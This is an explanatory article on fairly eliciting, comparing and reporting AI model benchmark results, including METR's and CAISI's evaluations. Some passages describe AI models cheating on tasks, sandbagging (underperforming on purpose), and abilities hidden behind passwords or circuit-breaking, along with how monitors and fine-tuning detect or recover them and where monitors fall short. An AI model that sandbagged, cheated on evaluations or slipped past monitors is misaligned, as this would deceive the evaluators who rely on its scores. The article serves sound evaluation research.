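**Reviewing failed runs can help separate technical failures from real ones.** METR reviewed many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model and identified seven tasks that were ambiguous or required something the agent didn't have. Removing them lengthened the model's time horizon by about 28% and GPT-5's by the same proportion, so the faulty tasks had lowered both estimates without affecting the comparison. METR admits that the procedure is biased, because looking for faults only in failed runs will reveal only reasons to raise the score.

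METR also looked for successes that shouldn't count. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them by hand. A tester who compares models needs to apply both kinds of correction to all of them, because investigating only the model whose score looks surprisingly low gives that model extra help.

There is no established way to sort failures into types. METR (2024) proposed categories in its early guidelines but warned that it had not confirmed them experimentally and that its recommendations were reasoned guesses.

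**Reading transcripts** can reveal that an agent understood a task but couldn't get a tool to work, which the pass rate can't show. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, also from the UK institute, notes that a pass rate "says nothing about whether a model can be engineered to solve more tasks". Transcripts may suggest a fix, but the tester has to make the change and rerun the test to find out whether it helps. Some providers hide the model's reasoning, which makes its mistakes harder to explain. In a comparison, the fairest method would be to read the same number of failed runs for each model, if possible without knowing which model produced them.

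One way to check for under-elicitation is to raise the token budget. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used in any evaluation. The model used them productively but gained only modestly beyond 5 million, so the token limit is unlikely to have held it back. As with any plateau, though, the scaffold may have been the limit instead.

One way to check for under-elicitation is to **swap the scaffold**. METR tried Codex and a simple scaffold that summarises long conversations automatically, and both seemed to do worse than its usual one. However, the summarising scaffold was fairly untuned, while METR had worked much more on its usual one. If either alternative had done much better, it would have shown that the usual scaffold was bad. Since neither did, METR could conclude only that its scaffold was better than these two on roughly similar tasks.

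Evaluators should ask the developer about possible faults, because some can't be seen from outside. METR learned which version of the model was final on November 11. The next day, it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. Reading transcripts would not have reliably revealed this.

METR had also sent OpenAI a list of questions. OpenAI's answers included these assurances:

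- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.
- Its training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
- It had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.

METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. The assurances also cover only what OpenAI knew at the time, so even if they were true, OpenAI could have discovered a better setting later.

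A comparison is unbalanced if only one developer answers the evaluator's questions, so the evaluator should ask every developer the same questions and report which developers answered.

### Testing the checks on models with hidden abilities

Evaluators normally don't know what a model's best score would be, so they can't tell how close elicitation came to it. Researchers get around this with models trained to hide an ability, such as the password-protected ones in the first section. They know the score with the ability available and the score with it hidden, so they can measure how much of the difference a technique recovers:

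share recovered = (score after elicitation − hidden score) ÷ (full score − hidden score)

Suppose a model scores 65 with the right password and 25 without it. If a tester who doesn't know the password raises the score to 55 with better prompts, the tester has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75%.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested several techniques on models with hidden abilities. Some revealed the ability only when given a password. Others used circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing and is meant to hide the ability more thoroughly. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the ability in both kinds of model, but activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs, did not. When the hidden ability was writing code, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever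 possible.

That result should worry anyone who compares models only by changing prompts, because agent tests are more like writing code than answering multiple-choice questions. Evaluators can't always follow the paper's advice, though. They can fine-tune an open-weight model themselves, but a closed model's developer may not allow it, and fine-tuning only the open model would break the rule of equal tuning. Fine-tuning can also teach a model a skill it didn't have, in which case the higher score doesn't reveal a hidden ability.

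METR has since tested a check for sandbagging on artificial examples. Its monitor, based on GPT-5, reads a model's reasoning for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, and it caught 79% of the examples. METR also examined 81 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max transcripts with visible reasoning, 51 with the monitor and 30 by hand. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. This is weak evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging. METR acknowledges that it might not find direct evidence even if sandbagging was happening. A model could underperform without writing anything about it, and a monitor tested on written examples can't measure how often that happens.

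### Why no check proves full elicitation

Each of these checks compares the current score with the score under an alternative setup. If the alternative scores higher, the tester has found under-elicitation; otherwise, the tester has ruled out only that alternative.

Spangher and colleagues tried to estimate what their search for prompts had missed. They broke prompts into short instructions, such as "no filler words", and counted how often each turned up in repeated searches. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many species live in a forest. If many species have appeared only once, there are probably many more to find:

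estimated total = number found + s × (s − 1) ÷ (2 × (d + 1))

Here s is the number of instructions found exactly once, and d is the number found exactly twice. If a search finds 60 different instructions, 20 of them once and 9 of them twice, the estimated total is 60 + 19 = 79. Spangher and colleagues then projected how high the score would go if they found the rest of the instructions.

When the researchers fitted the projections to the early part of a search, later prompts exceeded the projected ceiling 27% of the time, against a target of 5%. A stricter method reduced this to 2.4% over short distances, but on only six benchmarks. The estimate also depended on which model proposed the instructions. For one benchmark, it was 337 instructions with a small model and 1,061 with a leading one. Spangher and colleagues say their ceiling applies only to their own way of generating prompts.

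They also point out that on a benchmark with fixed answers, the best score over all possible prompts is 100%, because a prompt could contain the answers. "Fully elicited" therefore has no meaning until the evaluator decides which kinds of help are allowed, and the maximum score depends on that decision.

Evaluators could keep tuning each system until the expected gain from one more trial is equally small, and report how many trials each one needed. In the invented example with scores between 40 and 60, that gain falls below half a point after five trials. For a system whose scores range from 20 to 80, that takes ten. Giving both systems five trials would equalize effort, but the second would still have more to gain from further tuning.

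This rule still covers only the kinds of change the evaluator thinks to try. Before OpenAI's investigation, a tester could have rewritten GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions many times and stopped when the gains disappeared, even though the harness was still discarding the model's reasoning after every move.

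## Testing the ranking and reporting the settings

Evaluators can never be sure they have found each model's best settings, but they can check whether the ranking changes between two reasonable choices of settings. The simplest way is to run both models under common settings, then run each under its own, for instance in its developer's product.

### The two-by-two test

Two models under two settings give four scores. The interaction is the amount by which A's lead changes:

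interaction = [S(A, own) − S(B, own)] − [S(A, common) − S(B, common)]

In the first section's invented example, A leads by 5 points under common settings and trails by 8 under each provider's own settings, so the interaction is −8 − 5 = −13 points. If the providers' own settings are the best found, the interaction equals the difference between the two elicitation gaps.

Whether an interaction of −13 points is statistically significant depends on the number of tasks. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 tasks and a score near 50%, that is about 3.5 points. The interaction combines four such scores, which doubles the standard error to about 7.1 points. An interaction must therefore be at least about 14 points in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, so −13 is just below the threshold in size.

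The two leads in the example are no clearer. With 200 separate tasks in each cell, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −5 to +15 points under common settings and from −17 to +1 under own settings. The test was too small to rank the models under either setting, even though the four scores seem to show a large reversal.

Even when the true interaction is 14 points, a test of this size will miss it about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction, an evaluator needs roughly these numbers:

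| True interaction (points) | Independent tasks per cell |
|---|---|
| 20 | 200 |
| 10 | 785 |
| 5 | 3,140 |

Detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a lead of the same size, because it needs twice as many cells and twice as many tasks per cell. Many scaffold effects in earlier sections are below 14 points, and few agent benchmarks have 785 tasks.

Using the same tasks in all four cells usually reduces the standard error of the interaction, because a hard task lowers all four scores and much of its effect cancels out. The evaluator calculates the interaction separately for each task. If A fails a task under common settings and solves it under its own, while B solves it both times, that task contributes (1 − 1) − (0 − 1) = +1. The standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by √n. If the results in any two cells have a correlation of 0.5, the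 standard error falls from 7.1 to 5.0 points, and an interaction of about 10 points can be distinguished from zero. If the results are uncorrelated, using the same tasks doesn't reduce the standard error.

Very small tests can't establish whether the gap between two models depends on the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet led Claude Haiku by one task out of 15 in three scaffolds and by three tasks in a fourth. The leads differ by two tasks, or 13 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about 26 points with 15 independent tasks for each combination of model and scaffold.

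Percentages also make the interaction harder to interpret when one model is much stronger. In the first section's example, software that halves every model's failures raises one model from 90% to 95% and another from 60% to 80%, which gives an interaction of 15 points. The gains are much closer in terms of odds (successes per failure), which improve by factors of 2.1 and 2.7. A guide from CAISI, NIST AI 800-3, recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can work on the odds scale and allow for differences between tasks. CAISI uses data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to illustrate how these statistical models can measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

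### Evidence that settings can change the winner

An evaluator who tries many settings can count how often each model wins. Li, Fan and Zhuang did this in *SafetyRepro* (2026) with three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on five safety-related benchmarks. They varied the prompt, the randomness, the number of worked examples and the scoring method, which gave 48 configurations on four benchmarks and 12 on the fifth. All three models got the same settings within each configuration.

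For each pair of models, they counted the configurations in which the first scored higher (N₊) and those in which the second did (N₋). With N configurations in total, the flip rate is:

flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) ÷ N

The flip rate is the smaller of the two models' win counts divided by the number of configurations. If A wins in 30 of 48 configurations, B wins in 14 and they tie in 4, the flip rate is 14 ÷ 48, or 29%. The paper states that the flip rate is zero exactly when no two configurations put the models in opposite orders. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the smaller count is zero only if one model never wins. The models can still tie when the rate is zero. A positive rate means the order reverses somewhere among the tested configurations, but doesn't measure by how many points.

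The table gives the highest flip rate of any pair of models and how many of the six possible orderings of the three models appeared.

| Benchmark | Subject | Highest flip rate | Orderings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | Needless refusals | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 25.0% | 3 |

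On every benchmark, changing only the settings could reverse the order of at least one pair of models. On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any ranking of the three models by choosing among reasonable-looking configurations, while truthfully reporting that every model had the same settings.

Some of these reversals depend on the choice of prompt or scoring method. On CrowS-Pairs, they disappeared when Li, Fan and Zhuang left out a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. On TruthfulQA, the order never changed among the 12 configurations that scored the probability of each answer. Among the 36 that scored written answers, the highest flip rate was 36.1%. Part of the 47.9% therefore comes from mixing two scoring methods that measure different things.

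The flip rate also counts a lead of one question the same as a lead of 100. The benchmarks had about 295 questions each, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. Two equally good models could therefore swap places by luck in nearly half the configurations. Li, Fan and Zhuang checked for this on TruthfulQA with three samples, each containing 80% of the questions. The order held, apart from one tie, but they checked only four configurations, and the samples shared most of their questions. The study is good evidence that equal settings don't guarantee a single ranking for small, similar models, but it tells us little about leading models on agent tasks.

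### Evidence that rankings are stable

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, seems to have found the opposite. Across eight agent benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, the study reports that rankings stay much more stable than scores when the scaffold changes. Its aim was to save money by running fewer tasks.

In the most relevant test, Ndzomga set aside all the agents that used one scaffold. He chose a subset of tasks using the remaining agents, then used the subset to predict how the excluded agents would do on the whole benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the correlation between predicted and actual ranks averaged 0.92, and another measure implied that about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. The predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores. Predicted ranks can be more accurate than predicted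 scores if, for example, the predictions are 10 points too high for every agent in a new scaffold, which leaves the order unchanged.

An "agent" in this study is a model with its scaffold, and each agent keeps the same scaffold throughout. Ndzomga compared each agent's rank on some of the tasks with its rank on all of them. He did not test whether one model still beats another after both move to a different scaffold.

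Suppose model A scores 70 and model B scores 60 in one scaffold, while A scores 55 and B scores 65 in another. Half the tasks might reproduce the order of these four agents perfectly, which would count as a stable ranking in Ndzomga's study. Which model is better would still depend on the scaffold.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* measures both kinds of stability on all nine benchmarks from Princeton's HAL leaderboard, which is also the source of seven of Ndzomga's eight. Reliability here is the share of the variation in a ranking that comes from lasting differences rather than from test conditions, so 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete agents, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models, depending on the benchmark.

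Running more tasks can't fully close that gap. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark can rise only to:

ceiling = V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(interaction) ÷ number of scaffolds]

V(model) is the variance from lasting differences between models, and V(interaction) is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better. If these are 4 and 2, reliability can reach at most 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.67, with one scaffold and 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.80, with two. On HAL's benchmarks, unlimited tasks would add at most about 0.10 to reliability. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, they would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153.

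These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. The study also estimates how closely model rankings from two scaffolds agree. For Online Mind2Web, the estimate is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, so agreement could be anywhere from almost absent to moderate. For CORE-Bench Hard, it is 0.852, and even the bottom of its interval is high.

Both findings can therefore be true. A published ranking of complete agents is often reliable for a buyer who will use one of those agents, but it is a weaker basis for ranking the models inside them, especially when the scores are close.

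An evaluator with a fixed budget will often learn more about models by testing them in a second scaffold than by adding tasks in the first. Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks can also help if the question is about agent work in general. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* projects that dividing the same number of tasks among nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

The two-by-two test need not be expensive. In Ndzomga's data, a full GAIA run cost $140 at the median and $2,829 at most, so four runs would cost about $560 at the median price and $11,300 at the highest. Ndzomga saves money by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44–70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks. This method suits routine rankings better than a test of settings, because it drops the hardest tasks, where a larger budget or better memory may help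 most.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge the fairness of a comparison only if they know the settings. A report should state the model version, reasoning effort, token budget and its unit, prompt, scaffold version, tools, host, retry rule, tuning of each system, safeguards and cost. It also needs the date of the test, because a provider can switch a model name to a newer version without notice. If the scaffold's maintainers can change what its package name refers to, the report should also include a digest, a code calculated from the software's exact contents that permanently identifies one version.

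There is still no binding standard for such reports. NIST published AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. Its notice, updated on February 10, gives no date for a final version. The practices are voluntary and mainly address technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI. They cover how to define an objective and choose benchmarks to match, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. NIST also asked commenters which practices are established and which are emerging.

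The July guidance from the international network, NAAIMES (2026), already leaves problems specific to agent tests, such as scaffold design and sandbox settings, to the draft (AI 800-2) and other documents. CAISI, the NIST centre behind the draft, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In November the centre requested comments on another draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help that an AI model gives people beyond what they already know.

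### How often the settings are missing

Two audits suggest that most published papers leave out much of such a list. The larger, *Frontier Lag*, began with 112,303 records of papers about language models from January 2022 to April 2026. A preregistered classifier selected 18,574 that tested models, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of the test. Among papers about reasoning models, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether reasoning was on or off.

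Abstracts have little room for settings, so the full-text figures are the fairer measure. Nearly four in five full texts on reasoning models still left out a setting that can change scores greatly. The audit covers applied academic research, so its percentages may not hold for developers' reports or leaderboards. The audit also proposes a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for authors to fill in.

The smaller audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), looks at agent tests more closely. It began with two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The reports had used different scaffolds, and an afternoon of reading did not settle which score to cite.

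The audit covers eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older benchmarks without agents. For each paper, one auditor read the text and the public code repository and scored how completely they reported the benchmark version, scaffold, model settings, cost and causes of failure. The auditor gave each item 0 if the information was absent, 0.5 if it was partial and 1 if it was complete.

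The agent papers averaged 0.38, and the older benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models, and none identified its test environment with a digest. Only two of the 12 papers fully disclosed their model settings.

The averages depend on debatable decisions. For instance, the original SWE-bench paper scored zero for its scaffold because it tested models without one, though Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept that another auditor might have marked that area not applicable. They planned to include 15 papers but dropped three, partly because they couldn't get enough of the text. With one auditor and 12 papers, the exact averages mean little, but the complete absence of cost figures doesn't depend on fine judgments.

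A comparison can be unfair even when the report discloses every setting. Li, Fan and Zhuang propose their own reporting card but warn that whoever chooses the configurations can still game it. For example, an evaluator could run all 48 configurations, publish only the one that favours model A and describe it in full. A report should therefore also state how many configurations the evaluator tried and whether they chose the settings before or after seeing the scores. Publishing the result of every run on every task, as Ndzomga recommends, would let others repeat the analysis.

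### A sample disclosure

Suppose an evaluator compares a closed model, A, with an open-weight model, B, on 400 software repairs. Each model attempts every task once under common settings and once in its own developer's coding product. The evaluator fixes both sets of settings before running the final tasks.

| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Version and test dates | Version of September 2; tested September 14–18 | Weights of August 20; tested September 14–18 |
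| Reasoning effort | "High"; average 41,000 reasoning tokens per task | "High"; average 18,000 |
| Budget per attempt | 4 million weighted tokens (new input 1, cached input 0.1, output 5) | Same |
| Attempts stopped by the budget | 3% | 9% |
| Prompt | Common: 210 words, published in full; own: product default | Same |
| Common scaffold | Simple loop, version 2.1, digest published | Same |
| Own scaffold | Developer's product, version 5.0.3 | Developer's product, version 1.8 |
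| Tools | Common: command line and file editor; own: product's tools; no internet in either | Same |
| Host | Developer's service | Outside host at full precision; within 1 point of developer's score on a public test |
| Retries | Up to three after a connection error; no errors left | Same rule; two errors left, scored as failures |
| Tuning | None; 3 hours spent fixing faults | None; 9 hours spent fixing faults, mostly in the chat template |
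| Safeguards | Public classifiers on; three tasks declined, scored as failures | No classifier; none declined |
| Total cost | $5,600 for 800 attempts | $2,400 for 800 attempts |
| Score, common settings | 58% | 54% |
| Score, own settings | 62% | 66% |

A leads by 4 points under common settings and trails by 4 under own settings, so the interaction is −8 points. If the results for each task have a correlation of 0.5 between cells, the 95% intervals are:

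| Quantity | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead, common settings | +4 | −1 to +9 |
| A's lead, own settings | −4 | −9 to +1 |
| Interaction | −8 | −15 to −1 |

The interval for the interaction excludes zero, which is fair evidence that moving to the developers' products helps B more than A. Both intervals for the lead include zero, so the test doesn't establish which model is better under either setting.

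B ran out of budget three times as often as A, so a larger budget might help B more. The three tasks A declined could have added at most 0.75 points to its score under either setting, too little to change the conclusion. A buyer satisfied with either product might reasonably choose B, which cost $3 per attempt compared with $7 for A.

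## A government comparison of US and Chinese models, checked step by step

On May 1, 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. CAISI (2026) called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI read DeepSeek's own results as placing the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI published most of its settings, so outsiders can estimate how much of the eight-month gap might come from those settings.

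### The tests and the single score

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. It gave each domain equal weight in the overall rating, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. The table shows percentage scores for three of the four models, with the three mathematics competitions averaged.

| Benchmark | Task | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises (agent) | 20% | 71 | 46 | 32 |
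| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language (agent) | 10% | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs (agent) | 10% | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 20% | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 10% | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 10% | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Three competitions | Mathematics | 20% | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| Overall rating | | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

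The overall rating comes from item response theory, a method that exam boards use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones, which lets it compare models that took different tests. It then put the abilities on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

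odds ratio = 10^(difference in rating ÷ 400)

Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points, so its odds of solving a given task are about 3.1 times as high. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high.

The lag comes from matching V4 Pro's 800 points to GPT-5, a US model with a similar rating that CAISI left out of its results table. If GPT-5 is also at about 800, the US frontier gained roughly 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, or 33 points a month. V4 Pro's 95% confidence interval is 28 points either way, less than a month of progress at that rate, but it doesn't cover errors from the choice of settings or benchmarks.

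The method also assumes that a single ability explains each model's results. V4 Pro does slightly better than Opus 4.6 in mathematics but much worse on abstract puzzles, so "eight months behind" is an average of quite different results.

### Judging the settings

CAISI ran every agent test in the ReAct scaffold that comes with Inspect, an open-source testing framework. It capped every model at 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and at one million on PortBench and the hacking exercises. CAISI followed DeepSeek's recommendations for V4 Pro's sampling parameters, context length, output limit and system prompt. It also retained the model's reasoning between steps and set thinking to the maximum.

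The design therefore mixes resource-equivalent and provider-optimised settings. This is sensible because it lets V4 Pro work as trained but keeps product engineering out of the score. CAISI also ran V4 Pro on cloud processors under its own control, which avoided the faults that hosting companies introduce.

To rule out configuration errors, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, getting 90% where DeepSeek reported 90.1%. This is good evidence that V4 Pro could answer single questions properly. But GPQA-Diamond involves no tools and no sequence of steps, so the check would miss a fault in how the model used tools or worked through several steps. For example, the serving fault that lost most of Kimi's tool calls in the vLLM investigation might not have changed a GPQA score.

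SWE-bench Verified is the only agent benchmark that both CAISI and DeepSeek used, and here the scores don't match. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives these figures:

| Source | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 80.8 | 80.6 | 0.2 |
| CAISI | 79 | 74 | 5 |

CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. In CAISI's setup, V4 Pro scored 6.6 points lower and Opus 1.8 points lower, so V4 Pro's drop was 4.8 points larger. That difference could be due to chance, since CAISI's score for V4 Pro alone has a standard error of 2.8 points. The comparison is also imperfect because DeepSeek probably took Opus's figure from Anthropic instead of testing Opus in its own setup.

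CAISI's budget is a more likely cause of V4 Pro's loss than the scaffold, which may not explain much of it. DeepSeek's in-house framework was nearly as plain as ReAct, giving the model only a command line and a file-editing tool, but it allowed 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens.

CAISI's caps aren't directly comparable with the much larger budgets of 10 to 50 million tokens that the UK's AISI has tested, because the units differ. In its later report on GLM-5.2, CAISI says it counts output in full, unique input at 23%, and total input, including repeats, at another 2%. At these rates, the 20-call run from the section on budgets would use 64,000 weighted tokens. If the run continued in the same way, it would reach the 500,000 cap after about 80 calls, with some 16 million tokens read, and the million cap after about 121 calls, with some 37 million read.

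AISI's results on larger budgets suggest that these caps had little effect on software tasks but lowered some scores on the hacking exercises. The cyber cap could have disadvantaged either side. Output counts in full toward the cap, so it most restricts a model that reasons at length, as V4 Pro may do at maximum thinking. But a higher cap might have widened the lead of the newest frontier models. CAISI could have resolved much of this uncertainty by publishing how many of each model's runs reached the cap.

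### How much under-elicitation would change the lag

Suppose that CAISI's settings held back V4 Pro and not Opus. To match Opus's rating, V4 Pro would need its odds of success to rise by a factor of 3.1. On PortBench, it scored 44%:

new odds = (0.44 ÷ 0.56) × 3.14 = 2.47

new score = 2.47 ÷ (1 + 2.47) = 71%

A 27-point gain from better elicitation alone would be close to the largest scaffold effects measured elsewhere. It would also put V4 Pro well above Opus, which scored 60% on PortBench.

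However, the calculation treats all tasks as equally hard, so it probably overstates the required gain. If V4 Pro always solved 30% of the tasks, never solved another 40%, and had a 47% chance on each of the rest, tripling its odds would raise that 47% to 73% and leave the other groups unchanged. Its overall score would rise only from 44% to 52%. PortBench also gives partial credit, while the formula assumes that each task is either solved or failed. A 199-point shift could therefore mean a gain much smaller than 27 percentage points on this benchmark.

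The overall rating gives a better test. When two systems take the same tasks, a model of this kind ranks them by weighted total score. With the weights in the results table, Opus averages 70.7% and V4 Pro 63.1%, a lead of 7.7 points before rounding. ARC-AGI-2 contributes 3.4 points of that lead, the hacking exercises 2.8 and PortBench 1.6. These add up to 7.8, and the other six benchmarks nearly cancel one another out. Even if V4 Pro reached 71% on PortBench, it would close only about a third of the gap, because PortBench has a tenth of the weight.

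A better scaffold or a larger budget would mainly affect the three agent benchmarks, which together have 40% of the weight. The next table shows roughly how the lag would change if V4 Pro gained more than Opus on all three. It assumes that closing the whole gap would reduce the lag from eight months to two, and closing part of it would reduce the lag proportionally.

| Extra gain for V4 Pro on each agent benchmark (points) | Share of the gap closed | Lag (months) |
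|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8 |
| 5 | 26% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 52% | 4.9 |
| 19 | 99% | 2 |

The SWE-bench results suggest an extra gain of about 5 points, which would cut the lag to between six and seven months. Under-elicitation would have to be about four times as large, and affect only V4 Pro, to cut the lag to two months. That seems unlikely, though a lag of five or six months is quite possible. These figures are rough because CAISI's fit also used older benchmarks, and they rely on CAISI's choice of benchmarks.

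### Why DeepSeek's figures give a shorter lag

The two-month figure is CAISI's inference from DeepSeek's data. DeepSeek itself estimated a longer lag, with V4 Pro trailing the best models in reasoning by "approximately 3 to 6 months", and called it slightly worse than frontier closed models on public agent benchmarks. In DeepSeek's internal agent tests, V4 Pro approached the level of Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, about five months before V4 Pro.

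Part of the disagreement with CAISI comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's comparison includes only two of CAISI's nine, GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. Opus leads by about a point on GPQA-Diamond in both sources. DeepSeek's comparison leaves out the three benchmarks that account for Opus's lead in CAISI's data. DeepSeek couldn't have run PortBench, because CAISI keeps it private, but it was free to choose other benchmarks on which V4 Pro did well.

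DeepSeek also chose the settings. For mathematics, it ran V4 Pro at maximum effort with a special prompt that asked for a rigorous proof, "to elicit deeper reasoning". It retested Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on two long-context benchmarks to standardise the configuration, but it doesn't describe doing the same for the coding tests.

Because the benchmarks and settings both differ, readers can't tell how much of the six-month disagreement comes from each. To separate the two, someone would have to run V4 Pro and Opus on CAISI's benchmarks with DeepSeek's settings, and on DeepSeek's benchmarks with CAISI's settings. The SWE-bench scores come closest to such a test, and they suggest that settings explain a small part of the disagreement.

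DeepSeek's more recent reports make the two even harder to separate. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes running most coding tests in the company's own harness, one in mini-SWE-agent to follow the benchmark's official setup, and a security test in Claude Code because of how Claude Code compacts long sessions. Each choice has a plausible reason, but comparing the model's results on benchmarks run in different harnesses also means comparing the harnesses.

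### Objections to the evaluation

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) object that CAISI's rating gap depends on the hacking exercises, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The weighted averages above confirm this. They also note that CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking exercises and used the statistical model to estimate the rest. That estimate of 32% has a fifth of the weight, and CAISI published no margin of error for it.

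The same critics cite Epoch AI's index of overall capability, which also uses item response theory. Since DeepSeek released R1, the index has put the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months. That range overlaps with the one moderate under-elicitation would produce, but Epoch uses different benchmarks, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

They mainly object that a simple loop with a fixed token budget fails to bring out what models can do. They want evaluators to use each model's preferred harness and model-specific prompts. This is reasonable for estimating what each side's systems can do, but it would not necessarily shorten the lag, since Opus might gain as much from Claude Code as V4 Pro would from its own preferred software. Brand, who wrote most of the critique, sees a smaller gap between open and closed models than Lambert does.

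The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI's chart shows the gap between US and Chinese models widening, while the index from Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. The two charts use different scales, and a steady lag in months can look like a widening gap in points if the leading models are improving faster over time. CAISI's text says only that the US lead tends to be roughly eight months. The Decoder also suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, but gives no evidence from the evaluation itself.

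CAISI's published answers to these criticisms are in the original evaluation, which predates them. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them for their results. It controlled budgets and scaffolds to make the models comparable, and it promised a fuller account of its method. The advance commitment is a good answer to the suspicion that CAISI looked for tests that V4 Pro would fail. It doesn't address the objection about harnesses or show that abstract puzzles deserve a fifth of the weight.

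### GLM-5.2 and the UK's cyber tests

Two studies from July 2026 give shorter lags. CAISI assessed Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro.

| Evaluator | Model | Subject | Similar closed model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | V4 Pro | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 |
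| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| AISI, July | V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, July | V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |

The drop from eight months to six in CAISI's overall results does not show that China caught up by two months, because the results for GLM-5.2 don't include ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark that contributed most to Opus's lead over V4 Pro. On the benchmarks where CAISI gives scores for both Chinese models, the two are close except on the hacking exercises, where GLM-5.2 solved 39% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%.

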